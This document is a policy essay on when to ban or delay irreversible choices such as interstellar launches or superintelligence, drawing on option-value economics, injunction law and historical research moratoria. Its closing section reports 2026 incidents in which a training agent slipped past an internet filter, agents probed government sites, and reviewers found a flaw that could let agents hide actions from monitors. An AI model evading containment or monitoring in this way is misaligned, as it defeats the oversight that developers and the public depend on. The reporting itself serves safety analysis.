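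Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, thinks settlement would benefit even people who stay behind. He compares it to the Bolshoi Ballet and the dome of Florence cathedral, which have enriched many people who had no part in making them, and he adds that a colony could help survivors on Earth rebuild after a collapse. If he is right, everyone would lose something under a ban, including the preservers. But most of the cultural benefit would survive a delay, just as the dome would still have enriched people if its builders had finished it fifty years later. His argument therefore counts more against Häyry's permanent abstention than against a temporary ban. However, even a temporary ban could prevent a colony from helping after a collapse, because the colony has to exist before the disaster.

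### Lifting a ban and recalling a launch

Supporters of a moratorium can accept that it has winners and losers and still argue that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than mistaken permission. The assembly can lift a ban it regrets, but it cannot recall probes that have already launched.

The German sociologist Claus Offe gave this a basis in democratic theory. According to a review of his collected essays, *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, one of their main themes is what democracy requires beyond formal majority decisions. In the early 1980s, when West Germans were arguing about nuclear power, Offe asked why a minority should obey a majority. One important reason is that today's losers may win the next election and reverse the decision. When a decision will bind people long after the majority has changed its mind, as with nuclear waste, the losers lack that reason to accept it.

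Suppose 120 of the 180 delegates vote to license the company's probes, and the next election replaces half of them. The new assembly can repeal the licence, but that will not bring back the probes. If the motion had failed, the company's supporters could have tried again the following year. On Offe's argument, the 60 delegates who voted against the launch have a complaint that the losing side in an ordinary vote does not, because they cannot undo the decision by winning a later vote. People too young to vote have the same complaint.

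The argument is weaker when a ban entrenches itself. Under a two-thirds rule, 61 of the 180 delegates can keep Article 4 in force no matter how often the other 119 vote to lift it. Lifting it may also get harder with time, like removing the government whose risk of losing power halved each term. Suppose the assembly votes every ten years, and the chance of lifting the ban starts at 50% and halves each time because more voters have grown up under it and feel comfortable with it. The chance that the ban never ends is then 29%. Participants in the online discussion defended the long reflection by arguing that a static society would seem less strange than Hanson thinks, since societies changed slowly for most of human history and many people vote for less change. But their argument also makes his fear of an endless reflection more plausible.

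The asymmetry can also reverse when waiting uses up the chance to act. A ten-year ban on life extension is irreversible for a woman who dies in its ninth year, because lifting it later cannot give her the treatment. Permitting the treatment would have been easier to correct, at least for people who could stop taking it. Delaying interstellar probes causes a more gradual loss. The expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach, but nearby stars will still be there after a fifty-year ban.

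The argument that bans are reversible works well for probes but badly for medicine, so it can't justify a single moratorium on every deferred question.

### Testing for attachment to the status quo

People may support a ban mainly because they prefer things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check. Suppose there were a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Anyone who thinks that raising it would be bad, and that lowering it would also be bad, needs to explain why the present level is best. LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies the same reasoning to the length of human life. Very few points in a wide range of possible values can be best, so it would be surprising if the current value were one of them. The test shifts the burden of proof to those who defend the status quo, but it doesn't show that the status quo is always wrong.

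*For A Deep Reflection* argues for waiting on the grounds that humanity is unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount of thinking before its largest decisions. Anyone who rejects more reflection should therefore probably want less, which few people do. This is persuasive against complacency, but it also applies to anyone who proposes a fifty-year ban, who should be able to say why forty years would be too short and sixty too long.

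The test doesn't work on the number of settled star systems. That number is zero and cannot go lower, so a preserver who wants to keep it there isn't claiming that an arbitrary point in the middle of a range is ideal. People who oppose the first nuclear war are in the same position, and nobody accuses them of status quo bias.

A drafter can avoid this problem by reversing the rule instead of the number. Each delegate could imagine that a ban had been in force for a century, and ask whether they would vote to lift it. They could then imagine that launches had been permitted for a century but no probe had yet been sent, and ask whether they would vote for a ban. A delegate who would keep whichever rule already existed may simply be attached to the familiar one, and should have to give a reason for keeping it. One respectable reason is that a new ban might ruin companies that had spent decades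 building launchers, while lifting an old one would cost them nothing.

Two people can both pass this test and still vote against each other if one would ban launches in both cases because a launch is irreversible, and the other would permit them in both cases because delay does too much harm.

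## Weighing the cost of waiting against the value of deciding later

Two people may agree on every fact about a launch and disagree only about whether a mistaken launch or a delay would cause the greater loss. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to weigh both losses in a single calculation. Judges use a similar calculation when deciding whether to block an action before trial.

### The irreversibility effect

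Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land whose value in its natural state is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Both papers found that planners who expect to know more later have an extra reason to put off the irreversible option, which economists call the irreversibility effect. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

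Suppose an assembly is deciding whether to license a fleet that will carry today's values to other stars. There is a 60% chance that those values are right. The launch is worth 100 if they are right and 20 if they are wrong, for an average of 68. A more cautious kind of settlement would be worth 40 if they are right and 70 if they are wrong, for an average of 52, so nobody would choose it today.

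Waiting a year costs 1. A planner who works only with averages compares 68 with 67 and launches. But if today's values are wrong, there is some chance q that a year of debate will reveal the error in time for the assembly to switch to the cautious plan, which gains 50. An error has a 40% chance of existing in the first place, so on average waiting gains

0.4 × q × 50 − 1 = 20q − 1

This is positive whenever q is above 5%. The assembly should wait even if the debate will probably reveal nothing.

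The result depends on the launch being irreversible. If a signal could recall every probe without any loss, the assembly could launch now, keep debating, and switch plans if it found an error. It would get the benefit of the debate without the losses from delay.

The 20q in this sum is the "quasi-option value", the gain from being able to use later information. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares it with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. In this example, their option value is the quasi-option value minus the cost of waiting, so when q is 50%, the quasi-option value is 10 and theirs is 9. An official who subtracted the cost of waiting from the 9 would be counting that cost twice.

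Choosing how many probes to launch is more complicated than choosing whether to launch any. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define the effect for such cases. Let x̂ be the first choice that leaves the most freedom later, which here is zero probes. Let x* be the best first choice when people expect to learn a lot, and x** the best one when they expect to learn less. The effect holds if

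|x* − x̂| ≤ |x** − x̂|

Better prospects of learning should never make people launch more probes now. Earlier economists had found many apparent exceptions, but Narain and colleagues argue that the real ones are special cases that probably matter little in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, one exception arises when people strongly dislike having more in one period than in another. They keep a large reserve against bad surprises, but if they expect to learn what is coming, they may need a smaller one and can use up more now.

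The example also assumes that information arrives whether or not anybody launches. If the assembly could learn what it needs only from a probe, it would learn nothing useful by waiting. It might then license a small scout that could observe but not copy itself.

### Higher costs, longer waits and rivals

If the loss from waiting is 5 instead of 1, waiting is worthwhile only if the debate has at least a 25% chance of revealing an error. If the loss is 10, the chance must be at least 50%. Above 20, waiting isn't worthwhile even if the debate is certain to find any error.

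Waiting also becomes less worthwhile the longer it goes on without revealing an error. Suppose that each year of waiting loses 1 unit of value and has a 10% chance of exposing an error if there is one. The first year brings a net gain of 1 on average. But each year without a discovery makes it more likely that the values are right, so the next year of debate is less likely to find an error. After ten such years, the chance of an error has fallen from 40% to 19%. An eleventh year would gain 0.94 on average and lose 1, so the assembly should launch despite the remaining chance of error.

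A rival may not wait that long. Let r be the chance that a rival launches first, and suppose that this outcome is worth only 20 to the party that waited. The gain from waiting becomes

20q − 1 − r(48 + 20q)

| Chance that debate exposes an error | Gain if no rival can launch | Waiting pays if the rival's chance of launching is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2% |
| 20% | 3 | 6% |
| 50% | 9 | 16% |
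| 100% | 19 | 28% |

Two parties with identical numbers could therefore both prefer to wait and still both launch. With q at 50%, each gains 9 if neither launches, but each should launch immediately if it thinks the other has more than about a 16% chance of launching. An enforced moratorium brings r close to zero for both, which neither can achieve through its own restraint. If the rival's plans are nearly as good as one's own, though, a party loses much less by being second and has little reason to race.

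### What delay costs in galaxies

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power a computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. A century's delay would then lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. With just ten billion biological people around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

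Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should care far more about safety than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay would lose a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His definition of existential risk also includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so a launch that locked in a bad enough mistake would qualify. According to an online encyclopedia entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, although Bostrom's paper introduced it for the loss from delay. A delegate who hears the phrase in a speech may therefore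 need to ask which loss the speaker means.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how fast the accelerating expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach of even a light signal sent from Earth. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and about three leave for ever each year, a yearly loss of about one part in five billion. Waiting 50 million years would put 1% of them out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%.

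Small increases in speed can easily make up for such losses. The volume a fleet can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so going from 80% to 81% of the speed of light brings about 4% more galaxies within range. That would offset nearly 200 million years of delay. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide better later or expect the action to improve. Faster ships would meet the second condition even if nobody learned anything from the debate.

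Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has guessed that delaying space settlement loses society about a billionth of the value at stake per year. That is five times Ord's figure, but it hardly affects the decision. In the example, where launching is worth 68, a fifty-year ban would lose about 0.0000034. Waiting would then be better if fifty years of debate had more than about one chance in six million of exposing an error.

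That result applies to humanity as a whole, if everyone waits. If one party waits alone, a delay of a few years could decide who gets the nearest stars, as the catch-up calculation showed. Ord also warns that his limits may not hold if cosmologists are wrong about the accelerating expansion.

The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe, and this assumption matters much more. Suppose each year brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth but spare a distant settlement. The expected loss from a year's delay would then be about a million times Christiano's figure. A fifty-year ban would be worthwhile only if the debate had at least a 17% chance of exposing an error.

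In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out, another species on Earth would probably develop a civilisation eventually, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations were about as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth around 75% less than people usually assume, which would reduce the expected loss from a disaster while waiting. That loss would still be vastly larger than the loss from galaxies moving out of reach.

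### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when someone who cared only about people alive now should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because it might cure ageing but might also kill everyone.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds in rich countries, they would have about 1,400. If the only options were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as

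(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk that it kills everyone. The break-even risk is about 97%. But a society could also wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long it should wait. In his simplest model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if people launch today, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it (a yearly fall of g gives r = −ln(1 − g)). The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀, which is 2.5% a year, and m₁, which is about 0.07%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

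| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it barely improves, waiting usually causes more deaths than it prevents. The justified wait is longer if people value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries, and shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

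The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after a system becomes capable enough, because they can then test the system itself. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. In another model, researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly, with no fixed launch date. This is the irreversibility effect again, since the pause is valuable to the extent that what people learn can change the decision.

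A commenter in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His disagreement is partly about today's risk, p, since someone who puts it at 95% should want years of delay even on Bostrom's model.

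These deaths count against a ban only if the forbidden act would have prevented them, so they are hardly an argument against a ban on probes. But a fifty-year ban on superintelligence might lead to billions of deaths. The number would be much lower if narrower AI systems could deliver the same treatments. Bostrom says that waiting fifty years for superintelligence could make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90% without it, since most of them would still be alive when it arrived.

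### Whether possible people count

On the 2026 model's assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. On Ord's figures, someone who gives full weight to everyone who might ever live should accept the same delay for an improvement of one part in five billion. These thresholds differ by a factor of about a hundred million, even between people who agree on every fact about the technology.

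Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, explains what the main theories of population ethics imply about how much is at stake in settling space. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, so future people dominate the calculation because there could be so many of them. On the average view, the long-run future also matters enormously, because most of the people who determine the average will live then. But a slightly smaller future population with the same quality of life leaves the average almost unchanged, so this view gives little reason to hurry.

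On a strict person-affecting view, which follows Narveson's slogan and puts no value on creating extra happy people, nobody loses anything when a galaxy moves out of reach, unless people now alive would have used it. Bostrom considered that possibility in 2003. Even a 1% chance that existing people could live long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies might give them a great deal to gain. Someone with this view would then have a reason to favour speed, because these people must still be alive when the resources become available, but also a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them first.

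A moderate person-affecting view gives possible people some weight, but less than existing people. Gottlieb uses an estimate of at least 10¹⁵ expected future people. If each counted for a thousandth as much as someone alive today, together they would still outweigh the present population by more than a hundred to one. So on this question the moderate view is much closer to the total view than to the strict person-affecting view.

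All of this assumes the future will be good on balance. Gottlieb points out that its expected value could be negative, depending on how much suffering it contains and how heavily suffering counts. If it is negative, postponing settlement is a benefit, and learning matters because it might show how to make settlement worthwhile.

### The courts' rule for interim orders

Judges regularly have to decide whether to stop something before they know who is right. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that they should try to minimise the irreparable losses that an early mistake might cause. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this into a formula. A distributor had sued its supplier for ending their contract and won a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. The supplier appealed. Under Posner's rule, a court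 should issue such an order if

P × (harm of wrongly allowing the act) > (1 − P) × (harm of wrongly stopping it)

P is the chance that the act will turn out to be unlawful. The calculation should include only harm that the final judgment can't repair.

Suppose somebody asks the enforcer to hold the company's fleet until the assembly votes in a year. In the earlier example, wrongly allowing the launch loses 50 and wrongly stopping it loses 1. With P at 40%, the expected loss is 20 from allowing the launch and 0.6 from stopping it, so the enforcer should hold the fleet. It should do so even if the launch had only a 2% chance of being a mistake. The case for holding the fleet weakens as the wait gets longer. If the vote were fifty years away and each year of waiting lost another 1, holding the fleet would be justified only if the chance of a mistake were above 50%.

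The court's rule gives nearly the same answer as the irreversibility effect but differs in two ways. It assumes the trial will reach the right result, which amounts to setting q at 100%. It also counts the harm from delay only if the act turns out to be lawful, whereas in the earlier example delay harms everyone, including those who end up with the cautious plan. An enforcer using the formula should multiply the left-hand side by its estimate of the chance that the assembly will find and correct an error.

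The restriction to irreparable harm suggests a way to make interim orders fairer. American courts usually require the party that wins such an order to put up security, which compensates the other side if the order proves wrong. The assembly could similarly promise to cover the company's storage costs and lost investment if it later approved the launch. It couldn't compensate people who died waiting for a forbidden treatment.

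The formula leaves out lasting benefits. A launch that is wrong overall might still give other people something valuable that nobody would take away, such as an asteroid warning system. A full calculation would subtract such gains from the harm of wrongly allowing the launch.

Some judges disliked the formula. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called it "intellectually diverting" and noted that Posner's own court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards. Will also mentioned the criticism that the formula would virtually abolish trial judges' usual discretion. That objection matters less for an enforcer, since many delegates would want an enforcer to have as little discretion as possible.

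### Where the sums break down

A judge can estimate P from statutes and earlier cases. The enforcer has no such guide, because the assembly has not yet decided what the law on settlement should be. If the enforcer instead predicts how the delegates will vote, the largest bloc gets its way before the debate ends. The chance that today's values are wrong is even harder to estimate, because the people estimating it hold those values.

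An official can sometimes decide whether to wait without knowing the exact chance of learning something useful. The official can calculate the break-even chance, above which waiting is the better choice, and check whether every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of it. If everybody can safely wait fifty years to launch probes, the break-even chance is about one in six million, and it would be odd to insist that the true chance is lower. If the break-even chance is instead 17% and reasonable estimates run from 1% to 60%, the calculation can't settle whether to wait.

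Scoring the outcomes as 100, 70 and 20 also assumes that people can compare them on one scale. Someone who thinks that humans have no right to alter other star systems won't accept any number of happy settlers as compensation. Averaging across moral theories doesn't solve this, because if the sum includes possible people, even a 1% credence in the total view could overwhelm everything else. The choice of scale would then decide the result.

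Bostrom mentions an alternative, a "moral parliament" in which each theory is one caucus among several. The difference of a hundred million between the two thresholds might make a bargain between the theories fairly easy. People who care only about the living could get medical progress quickly, and people who care about the distant future could get decades of caution about probes, with almost no loss to anyone. The bargain fails if one act brings both the medical progress and the permanent risk, as launching superintelligence might.

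The hardest case is when people never learn anything more by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, says that people gain nothing by delaying if they cannot resolve their ignorance. Some moral disagreements may be like this. An assembly that had debated for fifty years without changing many minds would have good evidence that q was low, but it might keep waiting anyway. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always decides to enter the cold water in another minute. A launch could also remain a few decades away forever if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

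Debate can also convince people of something false. Suppose that when today's values are right, the assembly has a chance f of wrongly concluding that they are mistaken and taking the cautious plan, worth 40 instead of 100. The gain from waiting is then 20q − 36f − 1. If the debate has a 50% chance of revealing a real error, waiting is better only if f is below 25%. Propaganda, fashion or a persuasive AI with its own agenda could push f above that.

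## What moratoria on research show

Scientists have paused work they thought valuable several times while they found out whether it was dangerous. Some of these pauses ended in rules that let the work continue. Others ran past their deadlines, and some calls for a pause had no effect. These cases are useful evidence about what a drafter can expect from Article 4, although none concerned anything as permanent as an interstellar launch.

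### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself, to put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium *E. coli*. It is convenient for laboratories, but it also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a harmful modification might spread by itself.

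In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before a third type, which would join animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

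The pause was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were worried about a potential risk and had few data to support their concern. To prepare for the end of the pause, they asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

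The scientists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments could not enforce it, because they sat on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government and cannot give researchers orders. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that the NIH paid for most of the work, and that Cohen and Boyer, who had the biggest lead, agreed to stop. They signed the letter calling for the pause even though they were not on the committee planning the meeting, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

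The meeting to decide whether to lift the ban took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists spent four days there with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume behind barriers suited to its risk, with stricter standards at first and looser ones as people learned more. They also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

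The NIH turned that scale into guidelines in July 1976. Each experiment received a biological level and a physical level, which ranged from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). At the middle biological level, researchers had to use weakened *E. coli* of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so a spill could still leave about ten thousand survivors, which is why the guidelines also required physical containment.

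Most of the evidence about the risk came after the pause, from work done under the guidelines. In the late 1970s, for example, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria inside a P4 laboratory and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules as such results came in. Because most of the learning depended on contained experiments, people would have learned very little from a longer ban.

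### Who was missing from Asilomar

Critics complain that the scientists defined the problem before anyone else could. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, notes that discussion began within a small circle of researchers. Nobody yet knew for sure whether moving genes between species was ethical, or whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people. The organisers of Asilomar kept gene therapy and biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety.

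The organisers could not excuse leaving out the wider questions by saying they were too new. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how widely the press already discussed "genetic engineering" in the early 1970s, and how some scientists disliked the term because it drew attention away from medical benefits. A good defence of the meeting is that 150 people would never have settled the ethics of redesigning humanity in four days, and that they agreed on anything only because the agenda was narrow. But this doesn't explain why no comparable meeting took up the questions it left out.

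Some of those questions were settled before the public could discuss them. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The pause stopped certain experiments but did not cover who would own the technique, so the first movers were free to decide that.

The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the halt. A board of residents who were not experts in the field heard evidence from both sides and recommended letting the research proceed under slightly stricter conditions than the NIH's. The council made the recommendations law in February 1977. The National Library of Medicine's account states that none of the legal controls proposed in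 the 1970s became law, which is true of Congress but not of Cambridge. One city is a small sample, but its decision counts against the fear that non-experts would have banned the research.

### Pauses on work with dangerous pathogens

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. This is a type of "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities.

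On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their attempts to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Like the signatories of 1974, they had no legal authority over anyone else. Unlike those signatories, they said they were pausing to explain the benefits of the experiments, which they defended as important for public health, while governments and others discussed the risks.

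The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared that it had served its purpose and that work could restart in countries that had decided on their conditions. Those who depended on American money had to wait until the following month, when the US government finished its rules for funding such research. Journals had published both ferret studies in 2012, during the pause, so the pause stopped new experiments but did not keep the most contested results private.

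The second pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, an accident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had such funding to pause that work voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for deciding which experiments to fund.

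That took more than three years. An advisory board held hearings, a consultancy produced a risk analysis of about a thousand pages, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system of expert review, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The first projects to pass the new review included flu work in the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, where the dispute had begun.

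The new system covered only research that the department funded, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first several years. Officials kept the reviewers' names secret. The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime.

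This suspension was broader than the one in 2014 because it could apply to almost any infectious agent. NIH officials reviewed their grants and flagged dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The 120-day deadline for a new policy passed in early September 2025 without one. Nothing in the order lifted the suspension if the people writing the policy were late, so researchers were held up by a delay they could not end.

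### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that any resulting children can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

*Trust in Science* compares the arguments over this technology with those of the 1970s and finds the same sequence in both. Researchers first talk informally, then publish a call for a ban, then hold a large conference to work out the details. But the results have been different.

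In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies, because the technique was unsafe and society had not agreed on whether to use it. Laboratory research could continue. Governments would voluntarily commit to the moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, and found broad agreement among its own people.

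Governments never adopted this moratorium. If it had started when it was called for, its five years would have ended in March 2024. But more than seventy countries prohibit the practice under their own laws or policies, many of which predate 2019. Since late 2015, the United States Congress has repeatedly put a clause in its annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. The clause would lapse if Congress left it out even once.

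In May 2025, three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members mostly develop treatments that patients cannot pass on to their children, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against those treatments too. That gives them a reason to support a ban on other people's work, although it doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

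Several start-ups announced plans to work on embryo editing that same year. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. It said it would do only preclinical research until it could show the method was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bans in some countries may not stop a company that needs only one clinic in a country that allows the work.

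### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. If it also found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants, and perhaps nothing could get rid of it.

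The signatories included people who had been working towards mirror cells. They asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to fund the work, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They had no authority to forbid the work, and they thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

Researchers discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The main dispute is about where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and few people want to ban them. A mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, would help produce such medicines, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. A ban on only the finished bacterium might come too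 late.

This call has an advantage over the one in 2019 because it came before anybody had a product, a patient or a company that depended on the work, so little would be lost by stopping now. The condition for lifting the pause is hard to meet because the most direct way to learn how a mirror bacterium behaves is to make one. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but a reassuring result would leave considerable doubt about a whole organism.

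### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped part of its work in 2026. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. One reason was a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes as a cyberattack. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

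OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its training environments more strictly from the internet and to extend its automatic monitoring, which increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. Staff had to stop an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm about it was false. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

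About a month later, on September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it alone would judge whether that condition was met.

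During the pause before training restarted on October 1, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. In a review earlier in the year, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

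The second pause seems to have been the better test, since the company attacked its defences before relying on them. The first pause had produced new controls, but an agent got round them within weeks. During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

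Neither pause bound anyone else. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause shared with rival laboratories, though agreement looked difficult. By late September, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company can bear a two-week delay alone, but the calculation about rivals in the previous section suggests that it could not sustain a pause alone for years.

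### Why some pauses ended in rules

| Pause or call | Who could enforce it | What was to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody at first, later the NIH through its grants | Better knowledge or containment | Conference after 7 months, guidelines after 2 years |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Nobody | 60 days | Researchers ended it after a year |
| US pathogen funding, 2014 | Federal funders | A new funding policy | Policy after 3 years and 2 months |
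| US pathogen funding, 2025 | Federal funders | A new policy, due in 120 days | The deadline passed without one |
| Heritable editing, 2019 | Each country at home | About 5 years, then national decisions | Governments never adopted it |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody | Compelling evidence of safety | The call still stands |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | The company's own confidence | Training resumed within two weeks |

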